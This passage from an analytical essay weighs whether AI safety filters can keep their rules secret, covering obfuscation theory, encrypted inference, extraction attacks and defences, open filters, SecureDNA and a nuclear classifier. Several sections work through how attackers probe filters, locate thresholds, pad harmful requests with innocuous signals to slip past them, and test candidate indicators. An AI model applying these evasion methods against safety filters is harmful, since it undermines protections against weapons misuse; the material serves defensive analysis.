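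Barak and colleagues combine C and D into one program with a switch that selects between them. The obfuscated C may be too long for D to accept as input, so they modify D using a form of homomorphic encryption. The modified D gives out the bits of u in encrypted form and performs logical operations on encrypted bits. The attacker uses it to run C on the encrypted u, one operation at a time, and D reveals u if the result decrypts to v.

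Barak and colleagues call this example somewhat contrived. It rules out a method that can obfuscate every program, but it might still be possible to obfuscate a particular safety filter. If factoring large numbers is hard, there is also no method that can obfuscate every program in a simpler class, those made of a fixed number of layers of threshold units. A linear filter is a single unit of this kind.

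### When a perfect black box protects nothing

The impossibility result hardly matters for a linear filter. If an algorithm can work out a filter exactly by querying it, the rule owner could run that algorithm and publish the result. Barak and colleagues point out that this would count as obfuscation even by the strictest definitions, because the published version reveals only what anyone could have learned by querying the filter.

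An attacker who can see scores can learn the three-weight filter with four queries. An empty conversation scores −4. Conversations containing only one sign of a, b or c score −1, −2 and −5, so the weights are 3, 2 and −1. This is why *HE-OFT* returns only a label to whoever sends a query, even though it keeps its classifier encrypted. If the filter returns scores, publishing its weights and threshold in plaintext satisfies the definition of a virtual black box, because queries already reveal both.

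Verdicts contain less information than scores, and some facts about the rules never show up in them. A filter that blocks when 6a + 4b − 2c − 8 > 0 gives the same verdicts as the original, so nobody can tell the two apart by probing. Someone who wants to get past the filter can use either version. The missing information could matter more to the owner of a written policy, because verdicts show how the policy applies to particular conversations but not its wording or the reasons behind it.

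### Rules that resist probing

Some functions are practically impossible to learn from queries. One example is a pseudorandom function, which anyone with the secret key can compute quickly but whose outputs look random to everyone else. Seeing a million of its outputs does not help an attacker predict the next one. A filter that used such a function to decide what to block would keep its rule secret, but it would block about half of all conversations, whether or not they were harmful.

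An exact match against a long random string is more useful. Suppose an organisation stops an AI system from printing a 128-bit password with a filter that blocks any text containing it and allows everything else. An attacker who doesn't know the password will see "allow" every time, and would need about 10²² years to try every possibility at a billion guesses a second.

This filter doesn't need homomorphic encryption. The host can store a hash of the password, a value that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and compare it with the hashes of strings in the text, much as websites check their users' passwords. The host then sees directly whether there is a match. Hashing hides the password only because nobody can guess it. If the blocklist contained two-word phrases from a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there would be ten billion possibilities, and the same attacker could try them all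 in ten seconds.

Barak, Bitansky and colleagues (2014), in *Obfuscation for Evasive Functions*, study a broader class of rules with this property. A family of filters is evasive if, for every input x,

Pr[C(x) = 1] ≤ μ(n),

where C is a filter picked at random from the family, 1 means block and μ is a negligible function. Equivalently, an attacker who can make only a polynomial number of queries will almost never find a blocked input, even with unlimited computing power.

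They give the example of a software publisher who finds that certain rare inputs make a program misbehave. The publisher writes a patch that recognises these inputs and ignores them. Attackers could extract the inputs from the patch and use them on computers that haven't installed it yet. An obfuscated patch might prevent this. Like the agency, the publisher wants to distribute a filter without revealing what it blocks.

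Researchers have obfuscated some evasive filters. Earlier work covered exact matches and a few other simple tests. Barak and colleagues add tests of whether a polynomial of limited degree equals zero modulo a large prime, although their constructions rest on strong new assumptions. They also find a gap in the virtual black box definition, which covers only yes-or-no questions about the program. An obfuscator could therefore satisfy an average-case version of the definition and still let an attacker find a complete blocked input. They prove that this cannot happen if each filter in the family blocks only a polynomial number of inputs, as a short blocklist of exact strings does.

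Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker goal. It aims to hide as much about a program as any obfuscator with output of similar size could, but nobody knows how much that is for most programs.

### What kind of rule is a safety filter?

A typical safety filter is much closer to the linear filter than to the password check, where a wrong guess reveals almost nothing about the right password. A useful filter has to catch most of what it is meant to block, as the nuclear classifier did in Anthropic's tests. It is therefore the opposite of evasive, since anyone who asks an obvious question about weapons will probably find a blocked input on the first attempt. An attacker can then reword that input gradually until the filter allows it. If the classifier's score varies smoothly, small changes usually move the score by small amounts, so the point where the verdict changes reveals something about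 the weights.

This does not prove that a safety filter is learnable, since a filter based on a pseudorandom function also blocks plenty of inputs that are easy to find. A better reason to think it is learnable is that developers train classifiers on labelled examples, which works only if the examples contain enough information to predict the labels of new text. Someone who collects verdicts from the finished filter also has labelled examples and can train a copy on them.

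*Shuffling is Not Enough* (2026) provides direct evidence that encryption does not prevent this. It reports that an attack called SEEK recovered approximate weights of a neural network with 11.7 million parameters through encrypted inference, although the attack needed about half a billion queries.

A copy trained on verdicts will be approximate, and it could miss a rule that ordinary text almost never triggers. Probing may therefore expose only part of a filter. If the agency combined its classifier with a list of random document codes, an attacker could imitate the classifier without learning anything about the codes.

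### How encrypted-inference papers treat the problem

Recent systems for encrypted inference do not claim to prevent answers from revealing the rules. *Cerium*'s security guarantee excludes model stealing. This makes sense for a system that mainly protects users' queries, but a rule owner cannot rely on that guarantee to protect against probing.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) accept more explicitly, in *Gecko*, that anyone may be able to copy a prediction service through ordinary queries. Their attacker chooses inputs, decrypts the class probabilities returned and trains a copy on them. They call this access "an intended API disclosure, not a breach", and try to prevent only any extra risk from their own method of speeding up encrypted inference.

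In that method, the user's machine runs a large public neural network unencrypted to turn an image or a sound into a list of features. The user encrypts the features, and the server applies a small private classifier to them. Copying such a classifier could be easier than copying a whole network, because the public part has removed most of the irrelevant detail. The attacker only has to learn the short step from features to answers, which Wei and colleagues call a feature-space shortcut. To make this shortcut less useful, *Gecko* takes features from several layers of the public network instead of just the last. In their experiments, attackers who reused the public part had no consistent advantage over attackers who were free to tune their own models.

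The shortcut would be simplest against a confidential filter built like the linear probe in Anthropic's production-grade filter. If the agency supplied the probe's weights in encrypted form and the company could read the verdicts, the company would need to learn only the weights, because its own language model computes every number they multiply. It could also submit made-up activations that no real conversation would produce. *Gecko*'s threat model rules out the equivalent move by assuming that users submit only features computed from valid inputs.

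Defences against copying therefore have to work on the questions and answers themselves. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of how the two fields can help each other, suggests limiting how many inputs each user can send and accepting only authenticated data from particular sources, which would stop attackers from submitting specially written inputs. It also mentions rounding the confidence values in a model's outputs, which makes copying harder but the outputs less useful.

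## The case that leakage can be made slow and expensive

A rule owner may be able to tolerate probing if extracting the rules costs more than they are worth, or takes so long that they have changed by the time it succeeds. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a limit of this kind in its definition of an attack, where the attacker has a query budget, a fixed number of answers from which to train a copy. *HE-OFT* likewise claims only that copying its encrypted classifier takes a certain number of queries, not that copying is infeasible.

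### Returning only verdicts

An owner can start by withholding scores, because an attacker needs only about one score per weight to copy a linear filter. *HE-OFT* reports that 769 answers with scores were enough to recover a 768-feature classifier exactly. With only labels, an attacker needed 16 to 260 times as many answers to build a copy that agreed with the classifier 90% of the time.

Under encryption, this defence of returning only a label takes much more computation unless the key holder compares the scores. On one processor core, *HE-OFT*'s smallest classifier took 2.6 seconds per query to return scores and 443 seconds to return a label.

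An attacker who gets only verdicts can still search for the threshold. Starting from one blocked input and one allowed input, the attacker tests the point halfway between them, keeps the half in which the verdict changes, and repeats. Ten more queries locate the boundary about a thousand times more precisely. A linear filter is easier to copy from verdicts than a larger network because it has no hidden layers for the attacker to work out.

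### Capping queries

A query cap relies on extraction needing far more queries than ordinary use. *HE-OFT* puts the ratio at 100,000 extraction queries for every query an honest client sends. A cap can therefore stop an extraction campaign without restricting honest clients, provided the campaign uses a single account.

Several clients can pool their answers. In *HE-OFT*'s main setting, ten organisations share the classifier and up to nine may collude. A good copy of the smallest classifier takes about 12,000 queries, so the cap has to be about 1300 queries per client. This calculation is possible because the ten organisations know who the others are. A public chat service cannot do the same because it does not know how many of its accounts belong to the same person.

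In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. The campaigns targeted Claude's coding and reasoning skills, not the rules of a safety filter, but a group with 24,000 accounts could collect 12,000 verdicts by using half of them once each.

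Caps still make an attack more expensive, because someone has to create and maintain the accounts. Identity checks add to the cost, and Anthropic says it has tightened verification for the educational, research and start-up accounts that attackers exploited most. A filter that serves a few vetted organisations could enforce a cap much more reliably than one behind a public chatbot.

The owner also needs someone trustworthy to count the queries. In *HE-OFT* the server sees every query, but a corrupt server could refuse to count. The clients decrypt each answer together, but if decryption needs only some of them, an attacker can spread requests across different groups so that no group sees the total. The nuclear example is simpler because the agency decrypts every verdict, so it can count them without trusting the company.

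A cap does little against the company itself. A company that filters a million conversations a day needs a million verdicts a day, so a cap of a few thousand would disrupt normal service. If the company sees the verdicts, it can train a copy of the filter on its ordinary traffic, without submitting test conversations. And if a design lets the host read verdicts without a key holder, nobody can count them.

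### Adding random errors

Suppose the filter gives the wrong verdict at random with probability ρ, which is less than one half. The attacker's data now contain mistakes, but so do the verdicts that honest users get. *HE-OFT* cites a theorem from earlier work on how little this slows extraction. The number of queries grows by at most a factor of

8 / (1 − 2ρ)²

times a logarithm.

The formula is easiest to understand for an attacker who repeats each query and takes the majority verdict. If the filter is wrong a quarter of the time (ρ = 0.25), right answers lead wrong ones by 75% to 25%, a gap of 1 − 2ρ = 0.5. Chance variation in the average of k answers shrinks as 1/√k, so the number of repetitions needed to detect the gap grows as 1/(1 − 2ρ)². The logarithm, which grows slowly, is there because the attacker wants every majority vote to be right, and more votes mean more chances for an error.

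| Share of wrong verdicts | 8 / (1 − 2ρ)² |
|---|---|
| 10% | 12.5 |
| 25% | 32 |
| 40% | 200 |
| 45% | 800 |

These are upper limits, so an attacker may need fewer queries. The owner can get a large factor only by making the filter nearly useless. Even at 10%, the filter would block one harmless conversation in ten, and someone with a forbidden question could expect to get it through after about ten attempts.

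*HE-OFT* also tests adding random noise to the answers of a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. At one noise setting, the classifier's accuracy fell to 37%, below the 49% it would have scored by always naming the most common topic. A copy trained on 100,000 of these noisy answers still agreed with the noise-free classifier 77% of the time. The paper concludes that limiting queries is better than adding noise, because noise degrades the answers to honest users as much as the answers to an attacker.

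An owner could make the errors permanent, so that a conversation that gets a wrong verdict once always gets it, and an attacker gains nothing by repeating it. But the attacker would then change something the filter ignores, such as the greeting, and get a new verdict on what is effectively the same conversation.

If the owner adds noise to the score before comparing it with the threshold, errors occur only near the threshold, where they do less harm. *RobPI* (Xue, Zheng and Lou, 2026) adds noise to scores in encrypted image recognition. Its attacker tries to make a face-recognition system mistake an outsider for an administrator by making small changes to a photo, one at a time, and keeping each one that moves the score in the right direction. With noise, the attacker keeps some changes that don't help and discards some that do.

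If a change really moves the score by A, and each reading contains independent random noise with standard deviation σ, the attacker misjudges the direction with probability

½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ),

where erf is the error function from statistics. For a change as large as σ, this is 24%. For a change twice as large, it is 8%. Xue and colleagues report that their method, which also trains the network to cope with noise, cut the attack's success rate by about 92% and made attackers use more than ten times as many queries.

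They tested attempts to fool a model, not to copy it, though a user may only want to fool the filter. They recognise that an attacker could repeat a query and average out the noise, so they propose noise with a nonzero mean. This is a weak defence if the mean is the same for every query, because the attacker can remove a constant shift by subtracting one score from another.

Noisy scores can also undo the benefit of returning only verdicts. Suppose the three-weight filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to each score before comparing it with zero. It then blocks a conversation that scores 1 about 69% of the time and one that scores −1 about 31% of the time. An attacker who submits the same conversation a few hundred times can estimate its score from the share of blocks. Without the noise, repeating the conversation would reveal nothing new because the verdict would always be the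 same.

### Watching for suspicious queries

Detectors look for signs of extraction in the queries themselves. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences and six attacks on language models. Three of the defences were detectors, which learned from ordinary traffic and then examined queries in batches of 50. The study tested them on two of the attacks, with 1000 queries each. One attack, SeqKD, draws its queries from a fixed pool, 80% of which are real people's messages to chatbots. The other, QEDKS, starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and follow-ups.

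| Detector | SeqKD batches caught | QEDKS batches caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| PRADA | 5% | 0% | 25% |
| SEAT | 5% | 100% | 0% |

The false-alarm rates come from only four batches of ordinary queries, so the 25% rate means that one batch was wrongly flagged. The difference between the attacks is clearer. Two detectors caught every batch of generated queries, but none could reliably detect an attacker who asked the kinds of questions ordinary people ask.

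The other seven defences, which Liu and colleagues tested on three attacks each, are less relevant to a safety filter. Three rewrite the model's answers to make them worse training material, but a verdict of allow or block has no wording to rewrite. Their results also depended on the attack. One of them, ADS, lowered the accuracy of the QEDKS copy from 63.3% to 59.8% but slightly raised that of a copy made by another attack, SODA. Three more defences hide a statistical mark in the answers so that the owner can recognise a copy later. An owner could mark a series of verdicts only by making some of them wrong. One of the tests for these marks also found strong evidence of a mark in a copy trained on unmarked answers. The last defence compares a suspect model's behaviour with the original's, and it tended to rank unrelated models above real copies.

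### Queries that look innocent

Better detectors might catch more attacks, but cryptography limits what any detector can achieve. Suppose a filter looks at many yes-or-no features and blocks when an odd number of the features on a secret list are present (a parity function). An attacker can find out whether a feature is on the list by submitting two conversations that differ only in that feature and checking whether the verdict changes. A detector that looks for nearly identical queries would notice the pair.

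Canetti and Karchmer (2021), in *Covert Learning*, show how to ask useful questions without leaving such a pattern. They imagine a biologist, Alice, who has to run her experiments in a laboratory where anyone can watch. She wants to learn how a molecule's structure affects its activity, without the onlookers learning this or even finding out what she suspects. A covert learning algorithm has to meet two conditions:

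- **Completeness:** with high probability, the learner ends up with a rule almost as accurate as the best one of the kind she was looking for.
- **Privacy:** an efficient simulator that sees only random examples, meaning random inputs with their answers, can imitate the learner's queries and answers so well that no efficient observer can tell the difference.

The privacy condition is another simulation argument, but it protects the person sending the queries. Her queries contain a pattern that only she can use, and they look like random inputs to everyone else.

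Canetti and Karchmer construct such algorithms for parity functions and for decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no tests. Their proofs assume that it is hard to find a parity function's secret list from random examples when some of the answers are wrong, a problem called learning parity with noise. The problem is easy when the learner can choose the inputs, and covert learning relies on this difference.

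*Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) stresses that covert learning is meaningful only for rules that are hard to learn from random examples. If random examples are enough, the onlookers can learn the rule too. That would matter to Alice but not to someone attacking a filter, who doesn't mind if the detector's operator learns a rule that the owner already knows. But an attacker who can learn the rule from ordinary-looking queries doesn't need to disguise them. Linear filters can generally be learned this way, so the SeqKD result is probably a better guide to them than covert learning is.

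*Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) uses covert learning to establish a general result about detectors. It calls a defence complete if benign clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches adversaries before they can reverse-engineer the model. For models that a decision tree of moderate size can compute, it proves that no efficient defence that only analyses queries can be sound while meeting a basic form of completeness. The proof relies on a stronger version of the same hardness assumption. The attacker chooses all the queries in advance and doesn't need to know how the detector works.

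The theorem does not show that every detector for text will fail, because the disguised queries resemble random settings of the features, while in real conversations features tend to occur together. The paper extends covert learning to some cases where features differ in how common they are, but only if the features are independent of each other and the secret rule depends on only a few of them. An attacker would also have to write a believable conversation for every combination of features. The attack is easier for someone who can submit features directly, as a client of *HE-OFT* can.

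### Charging for queries and changing the rules

A service can require proof of work, in which the user's computer has to solve a puzzle before it gets an answer. If each puzzle takes one second, an honest user would hardly notice the delay. But an attacker who needs 12,000 answers would need only 3 hours and 20 minutes of computing time, and could divide the work among many machines. A more refined version sets harder puzzles for queries that look more useful for extraction, but an attacker who can pass as an ordinary user would still get the easier ones.

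Encryption already slows attackers down. At 443 seconds per answer, 12,000 answers from *HE-OFT* would keep one processor core busy for about two months. At the paper's estimate of 56 seconds per answer on a graphics processor, they would take eight days. The server does nearly all of this work, so slow encryption limits the rate of queries without making them expensive for the attacker, and the limit will loosen as the technology improves.

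Changing the rules makes an attacker's older answers out of date, but the new filter has to catch mostly the same conversations as the old one. If the owner of the three-weight filter raises the threshold from 4 to 5, a copy of the old filter gives the wrong verdict only on conversations whose old score was exactly 1. Larger changes would make the copy less accurate, but they would also change how the filter treats honest users. New weights also cannot erase what an attacker has already learned from probing, such as one of the agency's weapons indicators.

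The owner could also use a slightly different filter for every query. *HE-OFT* mentions this option but does not test it. Varying the filter changes only the verdicts near the threshold, and the server can do it without reading the query. A known attack defeats this defense but needs more queries.

### Defences that encryption disables

*HE-OFT* encrypts the query as well as the classifier, and the paper argues that this rules out several published defences. A detector has to read the queries to find a pattern. Adaptive misinformation gives wrong answers only to queries that look unusual, so it has to identify them. Query-priced proof of work uses a query's content to set how much work the sender must do. The server has only ciphertexts, so it can do none of this in the usual way. It can still cap the number of queries from each sender, because it sees who sent them.

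The argument is too strong for adaptive misinformation. *HE-Guardrail* chooses between an answer and a refusal under encryption, and its server never learns which one it returned. A server could use the same method to score how unusual an encrypted query is and return a wrong answer when the score is high. A detector could also produce an encrypted alarm for the key holder to decrypt. Both would add more encrypted comparisons, which are slow, and *HE-OFT* tests neither. Pricing is harder to make work under encryption because the server has to tell the user the price before doing the work, though it could charge the same for every query.

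Some monitoring doesn't involve reading queries. Anthropic traced the three campaigns partly through internet addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. A server that receives only ciphertexts can still record when they arrive and which accounts they come from. It couldn't detect the other sign Anthropic describes, tens of thousands of variations on the same prompt.

In the nuclear example the company can read the conversations, so encryption doesn't prevent it from running a detector. The information needed to spot probing is instead split between two parties:

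| Party | Sees | Can use it to |
|---|---|---|
| Company (host) | Conversations and accounts, but perhaps not verdicts | Look for suspicious wording, link accounts, set prices by content |
| Agency (key holder) | Verdicts, but perhaps not conversations | Count verdicts, watch how many are blocks, add errors |

The agency's half is useful on its own because a nuclear filter should block very few ordinary conversations, but it blocks about half the queries of someone searching for its threshold. An attacker can hide this high block rate by also sending many harmless messages. The reselling network that Anthropic described did something similar by mixing its extraction traffic with other customers' requests.

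The agency also relies on the company to say which account each verdict belongs to. This works if the prober is one of the company's users. But if the company itself is probing, it can spread its test queries over thousands of real or invented customers, and it controls the only detector that reads the queries. The agency could ask for copies of the conversations, but the company would then be passing its customers' messages to a government body.

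### SecureDNA

SecureDNA, a free service that screens orders for custom-made DNA, shows how a cap can protect a secret list. Companies that make DNA need to recognise orders for parts of dangerous viruses, but publishing a list of everything to refuse could help someone trying to cause a pandemic. The companies' customers also want to keep their own sequences private.

The company's software cuts each order into short overlapping stretches, which can be as short as 30 letters of genetic code. It then turns each stretch into a keyed hash, a value that nobody can compute without a secret key. Several servers each hold part of the key. The software disguises each stretch before sending it to these servers, so they never see the sequence. Each server applies its part of the key, and the software combines the replies and removes the disguise to get the hash. It then sends the hash to a database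 of the hazards' keyed hashes, where a match means that the order contains a listed hazard.

An ordinary hash would not protect this list, just as it would not protect a blocklist of two-word phrases, because an attacker could guess the entries. A virus with 30,000 letters of genetic code has fewer than 30,000 stretches of 30 letters, so anyone who stole a database of ordinary hashes could quickly check every published virus genome against it. With keyed hashes, the thief has to send every guess to the key servers, which can limit how many they answer. This limit protects the list even from someone who has a copy of the database, unless they also control enough of the key servers to reconstruct the key.

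A customer can still submit the genome of a known virus and see whether the system flags it. The customer learns mostly about that virus alone, because the system looks for exact matches. The same cap would protect a safety classifier less, because the classifier has learned general patterns and each verdict is evidence about many other conversations.

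## The case that a filter should not depend on secret rules

Query caps, noise and detectors are all meant to stop an adversary from learning the rules. An owner could instead try to build a filter that still works when everyone knows its rules, as cryptographers expect of their own systems.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published a list of requirements for military ciphers. Two of them were that the system must not need secrecy and should cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands, and that its users must be able to change the key whenever they like. The modern version, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that a system should stay secure when an attacker knows everything about it except the key.

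A design that many people use rarely stays secret for long, and outside experts can attack a public design before anyone relies on it. The US government chose the Advanced Encryption Standard, which now protects much of the world's internet traffic, through an open competition in which rival teams looked for flaws in one another's ciphers.

The integer scheme described earlier follows the principle. Anyone may know its formula, because only the odd number p has to be secret. If p leaks, the key holder picks another odd number and encrypts everything again. The new key doesn't protect ciphertexts that an attacker has already copied.

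The encryption in a confidential filter follows Kerckhoffs's principle, but the filter itself might not. If the filter catches harmful conversations only while nobody knows its weights, it depends on a secret design.

### Why a filter's rules are not a key

The weights of a linear filter make a poor key, although a defender of secret rules could argue that they are the key because everyone knows how such a filter works in general. The key holder can choose p at random and replace it at once, because one large odd number protects a message about as well as another. The weights 3, 2 and −1 are useful only because they fit the difference between harmful and harmless conversations. Random weights would make a useless filter, and any good replacement would share many of the old filter's mistakes.

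Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) gives repair times for the classifiers that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic says it can often fix a weakness in 1 to 10 days by adjusting the classifiers. A fundamental flaw may require a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

Publishing a good cipher doesn't weaken it, but every current classifier makes mistakes, and publication makes them easier to find. Anyone who reads the rule 3a + 2b − c − 4 > 0 can see that each sign of coursework lowers the score by 1. A conversation with a = 2, b = 2 and no signs of coursework scores 6, so six mentions of homework would get it past the filter. A reviewer who read the rule would notice the same flaw and might suggest counting at most one sign of coursework. The conversation would then score at least 5, however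 often the user mentioned homework.

With that change, the user has to mention fewer materials or ask for fewer quantities, which means giving up part of what they wanted. A filter that used only such features would come close to satisfying Kerckhoffs's principle. In practice, though, users can also reword a request so that the filter doesn't recognise the materials, and nobody knows how to rule this out.

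### Filters that anyone can download

Some developers publish their filters anyway. Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B* is a model with 0.8 billion parameters that checks prompts before they reach a language model. Astroware released its weights, the short policy it follows, its 29 categories of harm and its threshold, an estimated 65% probability that the prompt is unsafe. Its average F1 score on seven public tests was 0.909. The other open filters in Astroware's comparison, some of them many times larger, scored between 0.700 and 0.870.

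These results show that a filter can be accurate on standard tests without secret rules, but not that it can resist someone who has its weights, because the tests use fixed sets of prompts whose writers didn't have access to HaloGuard.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes closer to Kerckhoffs's division between a public system and a private key. The weights are public, but whoever runs the model supplies the policy and can keep it private. The policy still makes a poor key because attackers can guess most of it. Any policy on nuclear weapons has to forbid roughly the same requests, so an attacker can write a similar one and test attacks with it on the same public model.

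A private policy could also leak through the model's text. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a test of whether users could extract the models' exact instructions when the models ran as ordinary chatbots. The larger model passed 99.3% of the time and the smaller one 86.7%. OpenAI doesn't recommend using the models as chatbots, and an operator who returns only a verdict gives users no text to extract the policy from.

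Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's unpublished internal filter, was better than the larger public model at applying several policies at once, getting every label right for 52.2% of test items compared with 46.3%. On two public tests, the models scored within about two percentage points of each other. Secrecy doesn't explain the gap, because these tests measured how well the models classify content, not how well they withstand someone who has studied them.

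### Testing, audit and appeal

ROOST, a non-profit that worked with OpenAI on the release, supports openness on principle. Its chief technology officer, Vinay Rao, told OpenAI that "Organizations deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies".

Outsiders can use a published filter to check its developer's claims. On a multilingual test, Astroware found that HaloGuard wrongly flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in Indic languages, compared with 22.1% in English. A Hindi speaker can run the filter on other prompts and see whether it does better. Astroware also reviewed 1420 apparent mistakes on public tests and blamed 51.5% on wrong labels in the tests. Anyone who doubts this can run the same prompts and judge the answers. Publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will, though, and Astroware's download page recorded 15 downloads in the previous month.

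When a filter wrongly blocks a message, the sender can make a better appeal if they can read the policy and reproduce the verdict. A model's written reasoning is a less reliable basis for an appeal. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy it was given.

A confidential filter is especially hard to audit. In the nuclear example, the agency could add a rule that blocks criticism of the agency, and the company could not read it. The company could only submit test conversations and look at the verdicts, which is also how it would extract the rules. Caps, noise and detectors that hinder probing therefore also hinder an honest audit.

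An owner can allow some scrutiny by showing the rules to a few trusted testers, though everyone else then has to trust the testers' judgement. Anthropic gave government testers in the United States and Britain its detailed content policy and its classifiers' scores, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

### Unlimited private testing

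Publishing a filter's weights gives an adversary the same access as an auditor. HaloGuard runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory. If it checked ten prompts a second, an adversary could test 864,000 a day, with no query cap or monitoring. The adversary could also use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would lower its score most. An operator who secretly lowered the threshold from 65% to 50% would gain little, because the adversary could keep rewording the prompt until its score was close to zero.

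An unpublished filter can make this work much slower. Anthropic held a public challenge in which people tried to get past an earlier set of classifiers and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and Anthropic estimates that they spent 50 hours on average. The challenge had no comparison group with access to the weights, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from secrecy. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers it uses in production are smaller and may be easier to beat.

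Private testing also delays repairs. Anthropic looks for new attacks by monitoring its traffic, paying people who report attacks and having contractors watch online forums and black markets. An adversary who practises on a downloaded copy does not appear in the traffic logs until the attack is ready.

### What the nuclear agency shared

Some rules would be dangerous to publish even if the filter worked just as well afterwards. The nuclear-risk classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA shows how two organisations handled this without encryption. Anthropic's own account describes what each side shared:

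| From | To | Shared | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSA | Anthropic | Risk indicators, example prompts, checks of the classifier's labels | Classified information |
| Anthropic | NNSA | Claude for testing, synthetic prompts, the classifier's results | Users' conversations |
| Anthropic | The public | An outline of the method, overall accuracy | Indicators, test prompts, the classifier |

Anthropic also said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The NNSA's wider tests of Claude are more secret. Anthropic says in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that it receives only high-level metrics and guidance from these tests and does not publish the results.

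This secrecy makes the classifier's accuracy hard for outsiders to judge. In testing, it detected 94.8% of harmful prompts with no false alarms, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. Those figures are consistent only if about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that the test used more than 300 prompts, so only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless prompts would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of those 80. The test was too small to support Anthropic's suggestion that the classifier would not flag legitimate discussions, and the later false alarms over Middle East news contradict that suggestion.

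The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running. This is good evidence that it works on people who aren't trying to avoid it, but not that it would work on people who have read the indicators.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the classifier is needed. She argues that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, there is nothing for the classifier to protect. Anthropic's concern is broader, because it studies whether a model can guide someone through a long technical project, and such guidance could be useful even if every fact in it is public. But if the model contains no secrets, a confidential filter built from classified indicators would introduce them into the system.

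Encryption would make this less risky and would let the agency withdraw. *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and that the Department of Energy was reviewing all its contracts with the company. Anthropic has already read the indicators it received, and a review cannot undo that. With an encrypted filter, the agency could stop decrypting verdicts, leaving the company with ciphertexts it could not read.

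### What an approximate copy gives away

An owner may keep a filter's rules secret to protect their commercial value, make the filter harder to evade, or avoid disclosing dangerous knowledge. An approximate copy of the filter, such as one trained on its verdicts, undermines some of these aims more than others.

A copy that usually agrees with the original filter takes away much of the original's commercial value. Training HaloGuard took only about eight hours on two processors. It was harder to build its 1.26 million training examples, many of them pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. Someone who trains a copy on HaloGuard's verdicts can skip most of that work. The owner keeps an advantage only where the copy is wrong, or where customers need the filter to keep up with new threats.

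Even a rough copy of a filter often makes the filter easier to evade. Suppose an attacker's copy of the three-weight filter has every weight wrong and blocks when 2.5a + 2.5b − 0.8c − 4 > 0. For the conversation with a = 2 and b = 2, getting past the copy takes eight signs of coursework, while getting past the real filter takes six. The attacker adds eight, and the real filter allows the conversation. With a more complicated filter, the attacker's search will sometimes find conversations that get past the copy but not the original, but checking each one takes only one query to the real filter.

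An approximate copy of the filter may reveal no dangerous knowledge. Suppose one of the agency's indicators is an obscure material whose importance is classified. A copy trained on ordinary conversations could agree with the original 99% of the time and contain no trace of that material. But an adversary with a list of 1000 possible materials could test them all in 1000 queries, without a copy, by adding each one to the same borderline conversation and seeing which ones the filter blocks. The agency could make the answers less informative by also blocking some unimportant materials, though this would cause more false alarms.

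Some kinds of damage also last longer than others. An owner can repair a filter that people have learned to evade, even if it takes months, but releasing a new version can't undo the publication of classified facts or of a list like SecureDNA's.

An owner who is mainly worried about dangerous knowledge therefore doesn't have to hide the whole filter. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology, then runs Safety Reasoner on what they find. The agency could similarly publish a classifier that picks out conversations about nuclear technology, then check those with an encrypted filter containing only the classified indicators. Outsiders could test the public part, and the agency would have far fewer verdicts to decrypt. The company could still probe the encrypted part by writing test conversations about nuclear technology.

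## Who can read the verdict

Under plain FHE, the company can't read the verdict it has computed, so somebody has to decrypt it while the user waits. Whoever decrypts it can also count the company's queries and refuse to answer more.

The agency could decrypt every verdict itself, or several parties could each hold part of the key and decrypt together. The agency could also give the company a key that reveals only verdicts. This would be the most convenient design for an honest company, which would never have to wait for anyone else, but a dishonest company might be able to use the key to test the filter as often as it liked.

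### The agency decrypts every verdict

At a million conversations a day, the agency's server has to decrypt about 12 small ciphertexts a second. This takes little computation, but the server has to be available day and night. If it fails, the company must either stop replying to its users or reply without the filter.

The agency doesn't need to see the conversations. In the three-weight example it received the number 19,120 and recovered only the score, 1. A dishonest agency could learn more by choosing its weights carefully. With weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, a conversation with a = 3, b = 2 and c = 1 has a weighted sum of 10,203, and the agency can read all three features from the digits. The company wouldn't notice, because it can't read the weights. If the company also did the slower comparison with zero under encryption, the agency would get only one bit per conversation.

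The company still learns each verdict from the agency's reply, so it can probe the filter, but only as many times as the agency allows. This assumes that the company sends genuine results for decryption, not forged ciphertexts.

### Several parties decrypt together

In most practical FHE schemes, the main step of decryption is a weighted sum whose weights are the numbers in the secret key. Several parties can therefore split the key into parts that add up to the whole. Each party computes its part of the sum and adds a little noise to protect its part of the key, and the results add up to the answer. Some versions need every party to take part, while others need only a certain number.

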